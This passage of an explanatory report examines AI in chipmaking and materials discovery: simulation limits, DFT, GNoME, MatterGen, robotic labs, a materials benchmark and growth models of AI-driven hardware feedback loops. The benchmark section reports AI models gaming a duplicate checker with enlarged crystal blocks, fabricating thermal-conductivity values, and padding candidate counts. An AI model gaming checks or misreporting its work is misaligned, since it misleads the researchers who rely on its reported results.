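Engineers can't calculate an etch from first principles because the result depends on too many reactions between the plasma, the wafer and the chamber walls. Every practical simulator therefore contains measured values, which hold near the conditions under which they were measured. A new film, a new gas or a deeper hole takes the process outside those conditions, and engineers have to run wafers again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* points out that clean data on each new stack of films tends to be scarce. With too little data, a model fits the individual data points instead of the underlying pattern. Kanarik and colleagues expect this shortage to last even with better algorithms, because the most important measurements are those close to a target nobody has reached before.

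The waiting times differ enormously:

| Experiment | Time |
|---|---|
| Simulated etch of one hole | under 10 minutes |
| Laboratory experiments at Lam Research | a few days to weeks |
| Wafer through the whole process | up to four months |

The middle figure comes from I-Connect007, which reports that Lam's specialized laboratories can in many cases do weeks of experimental work in a few days, partly because they have the right equipment in one place.

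Many faults appear only after a complete pass, when a late heating step damages an early film or a small misalignment causes a broken connection. Six four-month passes, run one after another, take two years. If better predictions made two of the six unnecessary, development would go 1.5 times as fast. Companies make more than six attempts in that time by running many batches in parallel and testing short sequences of steps separately, but they can't use the result of a pass before it ends. Scheduling software can shorten each pass a little by reducing the time wafers wait for a free machine, but it can't speed up the deposition, heating and etching. Nvidia says that faster scheduling software has made TSMC's factories notably more productive.

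Lam's spending suggests that developing chip processes still depends heavily on physical experiments. The company sells process simulators and ran the etching contest, so it knows what software can do. Its laboratories support more than a million experiments a year, and Evertiq's *Lam Research to invest more than $3 billion* (2026) reports that it will expand them over the next five years to raise their capacity by more than 50%. Better simulation may increase the demand for experiments, because it gives engineers more recipes worth trying on a wafer.

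## Computers in the search for new materials

To find a chip material, researchers propose a compound, compute whether it is stable and has the right properties, make a sample, measure it, and fit it into a factory process. Computers propose most of the compounds and do all of the calculations. Robots and AI agents have begun to help make and measure samples, but fitting a material into a factory process still depends on engineers running wafers.

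### Density functional theory

A crystal's properties follow from the behavior of its electrons. Quantum mechanics describes their behavior accurately, but the exact calculation is far too large to carry out because the wavefunction of *N* electrons depends on 3*N* coordinates. Two silicon atoms have 28 electrons, so storing their wavefunction at only ten values of each coordinate would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

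Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of the electrons instead, which depends on only three coordinates. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density alone determines a system's lowest energy. In practice programs add up four terms:

energy = motion of the electrons + attraction to the nuclei + average repulsion between electrons + exchange-correlation

The last term corrects for how electrons stay apart from each other. Nobody knows its exact formula, so every DFT program uses an approximation. The program starts with a rough density, calculates the electric field that density produces, and then calculates how electrons would spread out in that field, which gives a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing.

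DFT needs the positions of the atoms as input, and for most hypothetical compounds nobody knows them. *Formula Graph Self‐Attention Network for Representation‐Domain Independent Materials Discovery* notes this limit and also that the computing required grows with the cube of the number of atoms. If a crystal with ten atoms in its repeating unit takes an hour, a model of 1,000 atoms takes a million hours, or more than a century. DFT therefore works best for perfect crystals. Many of the problems in a chip arise where two materials meet, and a realistic model of such a boundary needs many atoms.

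Researchers predict whether a compound is stable by comparing its energy with that of everything it could turn into. Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound AB, whose energy is 0.40 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements. A candidate compound A₃B could break up into AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, so the mixture would have an average energy of −0.20 electronvolts per atom. A₃B counts as stable if DFT gives it a lower energy than the mixture, such as −0.23, but not if DFT gives it a higher one, such as −0.17. The convex hull is the lowest energy that known substances can reach at each composition.

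The margins are often this small, and the errors are similar in size. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) cites a comparison with experiment across 646 reactions of this kind. The standard approximation was off by 0.07 electronvolts per atom on average, and a more elaborate one by 0.06.

### Learned models

A learned model is a neural network trained on the results of many DFT calculations. It takes the positions of the atoms and predicts the energy without calculating how the electrons behave. Its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so it can handle far larger structures than DFT can, and far more of them.

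Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery* ranks these models by how well they reproduce DFT results. The top model at the end of October 2026 was trained on over 100 million calculated arrangements of atoms. It scores 0.935 for discovery, where 1 means identifying exactly the crystals that are stable according to DFT. At that level the learned model is no longer the main source of error in judging stability, since even a model with a perfect score would reproduce DFT's own errors.

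Microsoft used a learned model called MatterSim to look for materials that conduct heat well. It picked out tetragonal tantalum phosphide. A laboratory in Texas made the compound and another in Illinois measured its thermal conductivity at 152 watts per meter per kelvin, close to silicon's, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim*. Chemists had made the substance before, but nobody had considered it as a heat conductor. (It also conducts electricity, so it couldn't replace the insulators in a chip.)

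This kind of search suits chips better than a search for unknown crystals, because chipmakers have usually adopted substances that were already known, such as copper.

### GNoME's crystals

The largest search for unknown crystals is GNoME, from Google DeepMind. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started from 48,000 crystals known to be stable. Their program generated candidates, mostly by swapping some elements in an existing crystal for similar ones. A neural network then predicted each candidate's energy. The network represents each atom as a point, links atoms that are close together, and passes information along the links (Graphcore, *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*). The team checked the most promising candidates with DFT and used the results as training data for the next round.

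GNoME found 2.2 million structures with energies below the initial convex hull. Each new crystal lowers the hull and can make others unstable. About 381,000 of the new structures lay on the final hull, and DeepMind calls these stable.

Graphcore notes that laboratories have made 736 of the crystals. Because they did so independently of GNoME, this is good evidence that its predictions can be right, but it doesn't show that GNoME led anyone to a new material. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum post, says its writer knew of no new material that had come out of GNoME.

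The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri objected in 2024 that few of the entries were at once new, credible and useful. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) summarizes their complaint that many proposals are trivial variants of known compounds or combine an implausible number of elements. According to Winsome Marketing's *The AI Materials Hype Cycle Hits Its Awkward Teenage Phase*, Cheetham also counted more than 18,000 that contain extremely scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and protactinium. Aduru's figures make this count plausible. Among 139,541 GNoME crystals for which DeepMind released a second calculation, 4,251 contain protactinium and 2,181 contain actinium.

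*A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) credits GNoME with over 45,000 new crystal prototypes, meaning arrangements of atoms that no known crystal shares, so "trivial variants" is too harsh a description of the whole collection. But the collection looks different from what chemists have made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used another model to pick out the GNoME structures that seem possible to synthesize. Of the four-element structures it picked, 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made.

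Computer searches are likely to make false predictions about crystals that contain several metals. The usual calculations assign each element its own fixed positions. In a real sample, similar metals often share positions at random, so the supposedly new material may be a known alloy or mixture.

DeepMind has since expanded the collection to 554,054 structures by including some that lie very slightly above the hull. In October 2026 Aduru rechecked the crystals with a second calculation that uses a more elaborate approximation for the exchange-correlation term, and about 13% of them no longer came out as stable. The share was 4% for one group of metallic compounds and 31% for a group of oxides that contain iron, cobalt or similar metals. Aduru notes that this measures disagreement between two methods, and that neither is known to be right about any particular crystal. Still, a laboratory that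 relied on GNoME's predictions would face very different risks depending on what it tried to make.

### Generating crystals to order

GNoME proposes crystals whose uses researchers must then work out. Microsoft's MatterGen can start with the properties researchers want and generate crystals intended to have them. It is a diffusion model, like the programs that generate pictures. During training, the program randomly changes the positions and elements of the atoms in known crystals, and a network learns to reverse these changes. To generate a crystal, it starts with random atoms and adjusts them step by step. Researchers then train small additions to the network on crystals with known properties so that they can request a particular stiffness or magnetism.

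The 2025 survey reports that MatterGen's crystals were more varied and more often new than those of earlier generators, and closer to the structures that DFT calculations produce. In a test published in 2025, Microsoft researchers asked MatterGen for a crystal with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals. The result is encouraging as a prediction of stiffness, but it is doubtful that the compound was new. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it had been in the literature since 1972, in a form where the two metals share positions in the crystal.

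### Robotic laboratories

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to automate the next two steps in the chain. Robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace, grind up the product and scan it with X-rays. Software identifies the product from the pattern of scattered X-rays, and if there is too little of the target, it chooses another recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab tried to make 58 predicted materials and reported 41 new compounds in 17 days, according to One Giant Leap's *AI and the new materials boom*.

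In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. The software had misread many of the X-ray patterns. It had also treated the elements as ordered, as in the DFT predictions, when the samples were probably known compounds with the same elements mixed at random. Ordered and disordered arrangements can give nearly the same X-ray pattern, and a chemist would have checked the weak features that distinguish them.

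The robots worked, making dozens of samples without human help in little more than two weeks. Most of the criticism concerned the analysis. A machine that mixes, heats and measures does more than search through a list, so it fits premise (2) only loosely, even though its purpose is still to find a material. But the A-Lab makes powders, while most chip materials are films a few nanometers thick, which need different equipment.

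Several well-funded companies have taken up the idea. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped build GNoME, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, according to The American Bazaar (2025). TechCrunch's *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* describes their plan to combine three technologies that they thought had become good enough at the same time: a simulation proposes a compound, a robot mixes the powders, and a language model reads the results and suggests corrections. Another startup, Lila Sciences, uses AI to plan, run and analyze experiments. A photograph in MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) shows its scientists with thin films, the form of material that chips need.

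These laboratories are well funded, but there is much less evidence of what they achieve. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that the models are already powerful and that the weak point is the link between them and better experimental results. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, blame scarce data and the complexity of synthesis. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable store of experiments. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* suggests that the best collections are held privately by companies such as TSMC and 3M. If so, the chipmakers may benefit more from these methods than any startup can, and outsiders would be slow to hear of it.

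In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in materials research. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, had reported in late 2024 that researchers at a large American firm discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they had an AI tool. These figures should not be used as evidence for or against such gains.

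When people choose the targets, AI-assisted searches have produced real compounds, though only a few at a time. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that removed rare and toxic elements from an AI's predictions and picked six finalists. The team reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A group led from Singapore made two in 2025. *AI scanned 150 million material compositions* (Blizovsky, 2026) describes how researchers in Seoul used language models to extract data from 448 papers. They combined the data with physical laws and machine-learning models to narrow 150 million compositions to 37 candidates. They made two of the candidates, and both kept a high dielectric constant when hot, which could be useful for capacitors in electric cars.

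Nobody could have tested more than a tiny fraction of the 150 million compositions, so narrowing them to 37 saved an enormous amount of time. It's harder to say how much time it saved compared with a good chemist, who would never have considered most of those compositions.

### Material Discovery Bench

The most direct test of AI models on chip materials is Material Discovery Bench, which the startup Discovered Materials released in August 2026. In it, AI models search for a heat-conducting insulator for stacked chips. *Material Discovery Bench* attributes most of the energy lost in an AI chip to moving data between memory and logic. Stacking the two would shorten the distance and could cut the energy per bit by a factor of 10 to 100, but the insulators now in use trap the heat.

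A candidate has to meet all of these conditions at once:

| Property | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | above 20 W/(m·K) | carries heat out of the stack |
| Dielectric constant | below 10 | limits the charge that neighboring wires store |
| Young's modulus | at least 20 GPa | resists stretching |
| Shear modulus | at least 6 GPa | resists sideways distortion |
| Dynamic stability | required | atoms return to their places after a small push |

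Silicon dioxide has a thermal conductivity of about 1.4 watts per meter per kelvin, so meeting the first threshold requires roughly a fourteenfold improvement. The dielectric constant has an upper limit because charge stored between two wires slows the signal and wastes energy, whereas Intel wanted a high constant for its gate. Dynamic stability is a weaker requirement than lying on the convex hull. Diamond, for example, is dynamically stable but lies slightly above the hull because graphite has lower energy.

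The models worked alone for long stretches, using 30 to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per run. Their candidates were checked with DFT calculations. For each material, the model also had to write a recipe an experimentalist could follow to deposit it as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by thin-film specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading.

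All seven models found candidates that met the thresholds, and together they produced more than 500. Discovered Materials published the grades of four models' recipes:

| Model | Successful candidates per run | Recipe critically flawed | Possible to try, unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 4% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
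| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 12% | 0 |

The 1% is a single recipe, the only one of more than 500 that the grader rated worth attempting. Most of the others gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal rather than another arrangement of the same elements, and some would have been dangerous to try. The remaining three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, found between 1.3 and 3.0 candidates per run and had no plausible recipes.

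Some models also cheated. In an earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal is a small block of atoms repeated endlessly, so two blocks side by side describe the same crystal as one. The duplicate checker compared only the blocks, and Fable 5 got past it by submitting larger and larger ones. Opus 5 did this ten times in one run. In another run, Fable 5 made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row, even though it had been told to calculate the values and that the grader would recompute them. OpenAI's models cheated less but tended to become confused during long runs.

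Another of Fable 5's tactics is harder to classify. It found that a sheet of diamond-like carbon with hydrogen on its surfaces scored well, then tried thicker and thicker versions, noting that each would add another candidate with the same recipe. The versions have different formulas, but few chemists would call each one a discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri had made the same complaint about GNoME.

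According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026), the benchmark counts a material as new if nobody has recorded depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. The compound itself may be well known. This definition is sensible for a chipmaker, but it makes the 500 discoveries less surprising.

Aluminum nitride and diamond, both well-known insulators, meet all of the benchmark's thresholds in bulk. The obstacle is still depositing good films of them on finished circuits, so a new compound would help mainly if it were easier to deposit. Deposition is the part of the task where the models did worst.

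Discovered Materials sells AI search combined with its own laboratory work, so it benefits from a result in which AI finds many candidates and a laboratory is needed to sort them. The grades also depend on how reliable the grader is, and they remain unconfirmed until somebody tries the recipes. As of October 20, EconoTimes had reported no successful synthesis of the one plausible candidate, which the company was trying to make.

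The benchmark's published leaderboard has no scores for two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were both included in the tests of chip design. In November 2026 the startup offered a million dollars in prizes for five unsolved problems in materials science, as Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million to solve* (2026) reported. Before announcing the problems, it had leading AI models with internet access work on each one for several days. They made hardly any progress, according to Schock's *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI* (2026).

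Those problems are much harder than the benchmark. One is to explain superconductivity in copper oxides, which physicists have been trying and failing to do since the 1980s. Others are directly relevant to chips: improving DFT, relating the grains in a material to how well it conducts heat, and calculating the structure of the boundary between silicon and its oxide. Chipmakers have relied on that boundary for more than sixty years without a way to calculate its structure, so evidently they could manage without the theory as long as they could run enough experiments.

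### From a crystal to a chip

As of August 2026, no material discovered by AI was in commercial use at scale, according to Fernholz's *Discovered Materials is playing AI whack-a-mole to hunt cooler chips*. The closest are magnets without rare-earth elements from the company MatNex, and semiconductor materials from Panasonic and Citrine Informatics. Y Combinator says that Intel and TSMC have wiring materials on their roadmaps that were found by Akash Ramdas, a founder of Discovered Materials. But Y Combinator is an investor in the company, and a material on a roadmap can still fail in development.

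Synthesis is the first obstacle. A low energy means that a crystal would last once made, but doesn't show how to make it. Atoms arriving on a hot surface settle into whatever arrangement forms fastest, and may stay there even if it is the wrong one. For atomic layer deposition, chemists also need a compound of each element that evaporates without breaking up, reacts with the surface and leaves no unwanted residue. Each experiment takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. If each of 500 candidates needed 50 attempts at $300, testing them all would cost $7.5 million, most of the $9 million that Discovered Materials has raised.

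The sample then has to be pure enough. A lightly doped silicon channel contains about one deliberately added atom for every five million silicon atoms, so an electrically active impurity at one part per million would outnumber the added atoms five to one. Structural flaws matter too. DFT predicts how well a perfect crystal conducts heat, but a film consists of small grains, and the vibrations that carry the heat scatter at the boundaries between them. A film can therefore fall far short of the benchmark's threshold even if the material's calculated value passes it.

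A new chip material also has to be compatible with everything else on the wafer. Finished wiring tolerates only about 400 °C, while good diamond films usually grow at 700 °C or more. The material must stick to the layers around it and withstand later etching and polishing, and its atoms must not migrate, as copper's did. Improving one property can also worsen another. Physics Magazine describes a battery compound found with machine learning that lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier candidates but didn't dissolve well enough to use.

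Reliability testing takes time by its nature, because a chip has to work for years. Engineers speed up wear by heating the chip. For many kinds of failure, the speedup is

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *E* is the energy barrier for the process that causes the damage, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 85 °C wears out about 33 times as fast at 150 °C, so a test of less than four months stands in for ten years. But nobody knows the barrier of a new material in advance. If it is really 0.5 electronvolts, the speedup is only 12-fold and the same test covers less than four years. Engineers therefore have to measure the barrier by testing at several temperatures. If they then change the recipe, they may have to start again.

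Discovered Materials says getting a material from an experiment into production can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Fernholz quotes its chief executive, Advaith Sridhar, as saying of the laboratory work, "this is the process that cannot be sped up." Sridhar says Ramdas could make about 20 guesses a day as a doctoral student, while the company's agents make thousands. But faster guessing saves little time if laboratory work takes up most of the project.

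The best argument for computer search is that better predictions can also shorten the later steps. If one candidate in ten survives development, a company needs ten attempts on average to get a usable material, and predictions that raised the odds to one in two would reduce that to two. Hemant Mohapatra, who led the investment in Discovered Materials, told Fernholz that the field doesn't lack candidates and that "filtering them correctly and synthesizing them is the bottleneck." Computers could do much of the filtering. Because large companies develop several candidates at once, calendar time would fall by less than the number of attempts, but the saving could still be years.

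Investors and governments are funding AI companies to search for new materials. *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department awarded the company $500 million in June 2026. CuspAI, a British company, raised $450 million and recruited Nvidia, Meta and more than 40 other partners (Dina, 2026, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*). Not all of this money is meant to make chips faster. SandboxAQ's task is to replace rare-earth elements and PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorine compounds, and it might succeed completely without improving chip performance.

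Screening for materials that can be manufactured requires knowledge of the factory, which few outsiders have. Northwestern University's *New materials could keep electrons moving in tiny chips* (2026) describes a search for wiring materials in which IBM supplied this knowledge. The researchers screened for compounds that can withstand the temperatures and processing steps of a chip factory. They also worked out which crystal surfaces to use and which elements to add, so that experimentalists would know where to start.

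## What changes when AI does the research

Most of the computers in chip design, factories and materials laboratories are tools that people use. A faster simulator saves an engineer time, but the engineer still has to read the result and decide what to try next. To make more of these decisions, a company has to hire more engineers, who take years to train. AI systems that could do the engineer's whole job would remove this limit. The size of the workforce would then depend on the number and quality of a company's chips.

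A chipmaker might spend a fixed sum each year on computers, enough to run 1,000 AI engineers. Once chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar, the same sum pays for 2,000 of them, or for 1,000 that work twice as fast. Better hardware has then doubled the research effort, which goes into improving the hardware further. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* leaves open whether or when such AI workers will be ready and discusses what would follow if they were. For hardware, the result depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

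### A growth model

Let *S* be the quality of hardware, such as computing per dollar, and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. A common model in economics is

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

where *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. If *λ* is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly the work gets harder. If *β* is 0.2, then each time hardware becomes twice as good, the pace that a given effort can achieve drops by 13%.

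With a fixed research effort, progress keeps slowing down. But if AI does the research and the effort rises in proportion to hardware quality, then *R* = *cS* for some constant *c*, and

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *c*^*λ* × *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as hardware improves. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows, though less than it would with a fixed effort. Yudkowsky's equation for researchers who run on their own chips is the special case in which *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0, so the work never gets harder.

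The same model covers computers that only assist researchers. If they raise the pace in proportion to *S*^*b*, a fixed number of researchers can make progress accelerate only if *b* is larger than *β*. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers gave a *b* of 0.012, so even slight diminishing returns would prevent that acceleration.

### An estimate from Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They treated the doubling of transistors per chip every two years as constant growth of 35% a year. To estimate research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, or 6.8%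 a year.

Since the pace stayed constant, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty:

*λ* × (growth rate of *R*) = *β* × (growth rate of *S*)

*λ*/*β* = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times and effort about 4.2 times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1, which makes *β* about 0.2, but the ratio doesn't depend on that choice.

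The ratio depends somewhat on whose spending counts, but it is well above 1 by all three of these measures. If each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold and the ratio is about 7. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise and a ratio of 4.6. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, which gives a ratio of 2.6, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

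Few other fields look as favorable. Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of 3.4 for the American economy and 4.5 or more for corn yields. Both estimates put *λ*/*β* below a third. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether anyone should be surprised that doubling the density takes 25 times as many researchers when chips are already 32 million times as dense as in 1970. That is a fair complaint about the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, and it fits the low *β* for chips.

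If AI researchers took over with *λ* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, the first doubling of hardware quality would take about 18 months instead of 24, the second under 11 months and the third about six. Quality would become infinite after 3.6 years. This is impossible, so the model must fail at some point, which could come before or after a large acceleration.

The same estimate supports conclusion (3) for the past. Researchers' own computers improved enormously between 1971 and 2014, and the measured *β* already includes the benefit. *β* was still positive, so better computers did not make up for the growing difficulty of the work, and companies had to spend much more on research to keep the pace steady.

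### Why the estimate is too favorable

The main problem is that research spending paid for laboratories, test wafers and machines as well as people. The 18-fold increase bought more of everything, whereas AI researchers would add only thinking. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

*R* = *T*^*σ* × *E*^(1 − *σ*)

Here *T* is the amount of thinking, *E* is the amount of equipment and experiments, and *σ* is the importance of thinking. If *T* grows in proportion to *S* and *E* doesn't grow at all, progress accelerates only if *σ* × *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. With *λ*/*β* at 5, thinking needs to account for more than a fifth of research. If it accounts for half, the product is 2.5, so progress still accelerates.

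But this formula assumes that enough thinking can replace any number of experiments. With *σ* at one half, researchers with 100 times as much thinking could do the same research with a hundredth of the equipment. That can't be right for a chip factory, where researchers can answer some questions only by testing real wafers. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, thinking beyond that proportion adds nothing and can't cause an explosion, however large *λ*/*β* is.

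Some of the progress also came from outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues mention that an advance in a completely different branch of materials science may lead to a better chip. Such outside advances make the industry's own research look more productive than it was, and AI researchers assigned only to chips would not produce more of them.

Rapid growth in research effort could also lower *λ*. The industry took more than four decades to increase its effort 18-fold. An AI workforce might grow that much in a few years, and Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research expands suddenly.

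Finally, the estimate ends in 2014, and TSMC now plans to raise density by only about 6% a year. If research effort has kept growing by 6.8% a year, *λ*/*β* for density is now below 1, and density growth would not speed up even if the workforce grew in proportion to density.

Computing per dollar is a more relevant measure, since it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. For AI chips it has grown by about 49% a year, or 40% with continuous compounding, which Bloom and colleagues use. With effort growing by 6.8% a year, *λ*/*β* would be about 6. But spending on AI chip design has probably grown much faster than that, and much of the gain came from sources that will run out, such as shorter number formats. So *λ*/*β* for the next decade could be well above 1 or somewhat below it.

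### When only design gets faster

The model treats research as a single activity, but AI will probably speed up some parts of it much more than others. Consider a generation of chips that takes 24 months, with 12 months of process development followed by 12 months of design. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the generation takes

12 + 1.2 = 13.2 months

That is 45% less time, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant design would leave 12 months of other work, so faster design alone could at most double the pace.

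AI companies have already run into this limit, which is usually called Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more code, human code review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of the law. In software, the slow step can often be automated next, since an AI model can also review code, but process development is harder to automate because it needs real wafers.

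In practice, process development and design overlap, because designers start work from preliminary rules while the factory is still adjusting the process. If each takes 24 months and they run entirely in parallel, making design ten times as fast lets designers finish ten rounds of designs for each process instead of one, but it doesn't bring the next process forward.

The gain from those rounds depends on how many good design ideas remain. Suppose process and design each normally improve chips 1.4-fold per generation, or 2-fold together. If the ten rounds of design produced as much as three normal ones, chips would improve by 1.4 × 1.4³, or about 4-fold, which is two doublings instead of one. But if designers then ran out of ideas, the next generation would improve only 1.4-fold, from the process alone. Progress would be slower than before AI until new kinds of transistors made further design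 improvements possible.

Chipmakers work on several process nodes at once, so the pace depends on the interval between nodes. AI researchers could staff more of these projects at the same time. But each node builds on lessons from the one before, so a company can't develop five in parallel and expect the fifth to be as good as if it had been developed after the other four.

### Three feedback loops

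Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate the ways in which AI could improve its own foundations in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought. They distinguish three loops, which differ in how long an improvement takes to benefit the AI that made it:

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen next | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
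| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Train or update a model | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Tape out and manufacture it, or develop a new process | Months to years |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Build factories and their machines | Years |

The size of an AI workforce depends on how efficient the AI software is, how many chips are available, and how good each chip is. If the software needs half as much computing for the same work and a company doubles its number of chips, the company can run four times as many AI researchers without any progress in chip technology.

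Materials science belongs mainly to the second loop, together with chip design. So someone could accept the whole argument about chip technology and still expect research effort to grow quickly through the other two loops. That larger workforce could then work on chips.

The delays rule out an infinite result by a fixed date, because no improvement can help until it reaches the researchers, but they don't rule out acceleration. If *λ* is again 1 and *β* is 0.2, hardware starts out doubling every two years, and each improvement takes two years to reach the AI researchers, then hardware would improve by factors of about 1.9, 2.2, 3.6 and 13 over four successive two-year periods. An observer would hardly notice anything unusual for the first four years. In its paper, Forethought likewise expects the loops that involve chips to start more gradually than the software loop, but thinks they could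 eventually become very fast.

### Wafers, factories and know-how

The need for experiments is one reason to doubt this picture. A wafer takes up to four months to pass through a factory, however quickly an AI engineer analyzes the results. AI also makes many mistakes that only an experiment or an experienced chemist would catch, as the deposition recipes in Material Discovery Bench showed.

Factories are another obstacle, because a new one takes roughly two to four years to build and needs machines from a handful of suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and its suppliers would have to expand too. These constraints limit the chip-production loop most, but they can also delay a new manufacturing process, which may need new machines.

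A third obstacle is that much of what a firm such as TSMC knows is unwritten. Its engineers have learned which small deviations matter and what a particular machine does before it fails. Intel copes with this through a policy called "Copy Exactly". When it moves a process to another factory, it reproduces everything that might affect the result, because its engineers can't be sure which details matter. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by about a year, blamed a shortage of workers skilled at installing the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. An AI model trained on every published paper on chipmaking would lack most of this knowledge.

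The objection about know-how is weaker if TSMC itself uses the AI. The company could give AI agents its machine data, maintenance records and failed experiments, and let them watch its engineers at work. Each AI company also has its own complicated research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that coding agents are now very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams have seen attendance fall at their office hours for researchers who needed help, and one has stopped holding them.

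The parallel is imperfect. Software leaves records of nearly everything it does, and an agent can rerun a failed program in minutes, while a factory records only what somebody thought to measure. When IBM's resist formed a skin, an AI agent might have suspected the air sooner than the engineers did, but it would still have needed a filter and more wafers to test that suspicion.

Factories are less of an obstacle to better designs, since existing factories can make newly designed chips, as TSMC did with OpenAI's Jalapeño. AI companies could also pay for more experiments. If AI made each experiment more useful, building more laboratories would become a better investment, and *E* in the formula would grow too. Robots might eventually do some of the building. But more laboratories don't help when one experiment has to wait for the result of another.

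This makes waiting for experiments the strongest of the three objections, and it probably rules out anything close to the 3.6-year explosion in chip technology. But AI could still speed up hardware substantially. Suppose AI triples research effort once and then contributes nothing more, while ordinary effort continues to grow at the historical rate. With a *λ* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2, the pace of progress triples, then gradually falls back as the work gets harder. After ten years it is still 1.5 times the normal pace, and hardware quality has doubled ten times instead of five.

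In the long run, this one-time tripling leaves hardware better by a factor of 3^(*λ*/*β*), which is about 240 if *λ*/*β* is 5 but only 3 if it's 1. So even without an explosion, the size of the effect depends on *λ*/*β*, and recent chip progress isn't enough to determine that ratio's current value.

### AI's share of research in late 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure input, and an agent can spend a whole day on work that produces nothing useful. OpenAI also said that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight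 hours, it reported that over half needed human intervention.

Its November report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives a better idea of results. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code to serve models to users.

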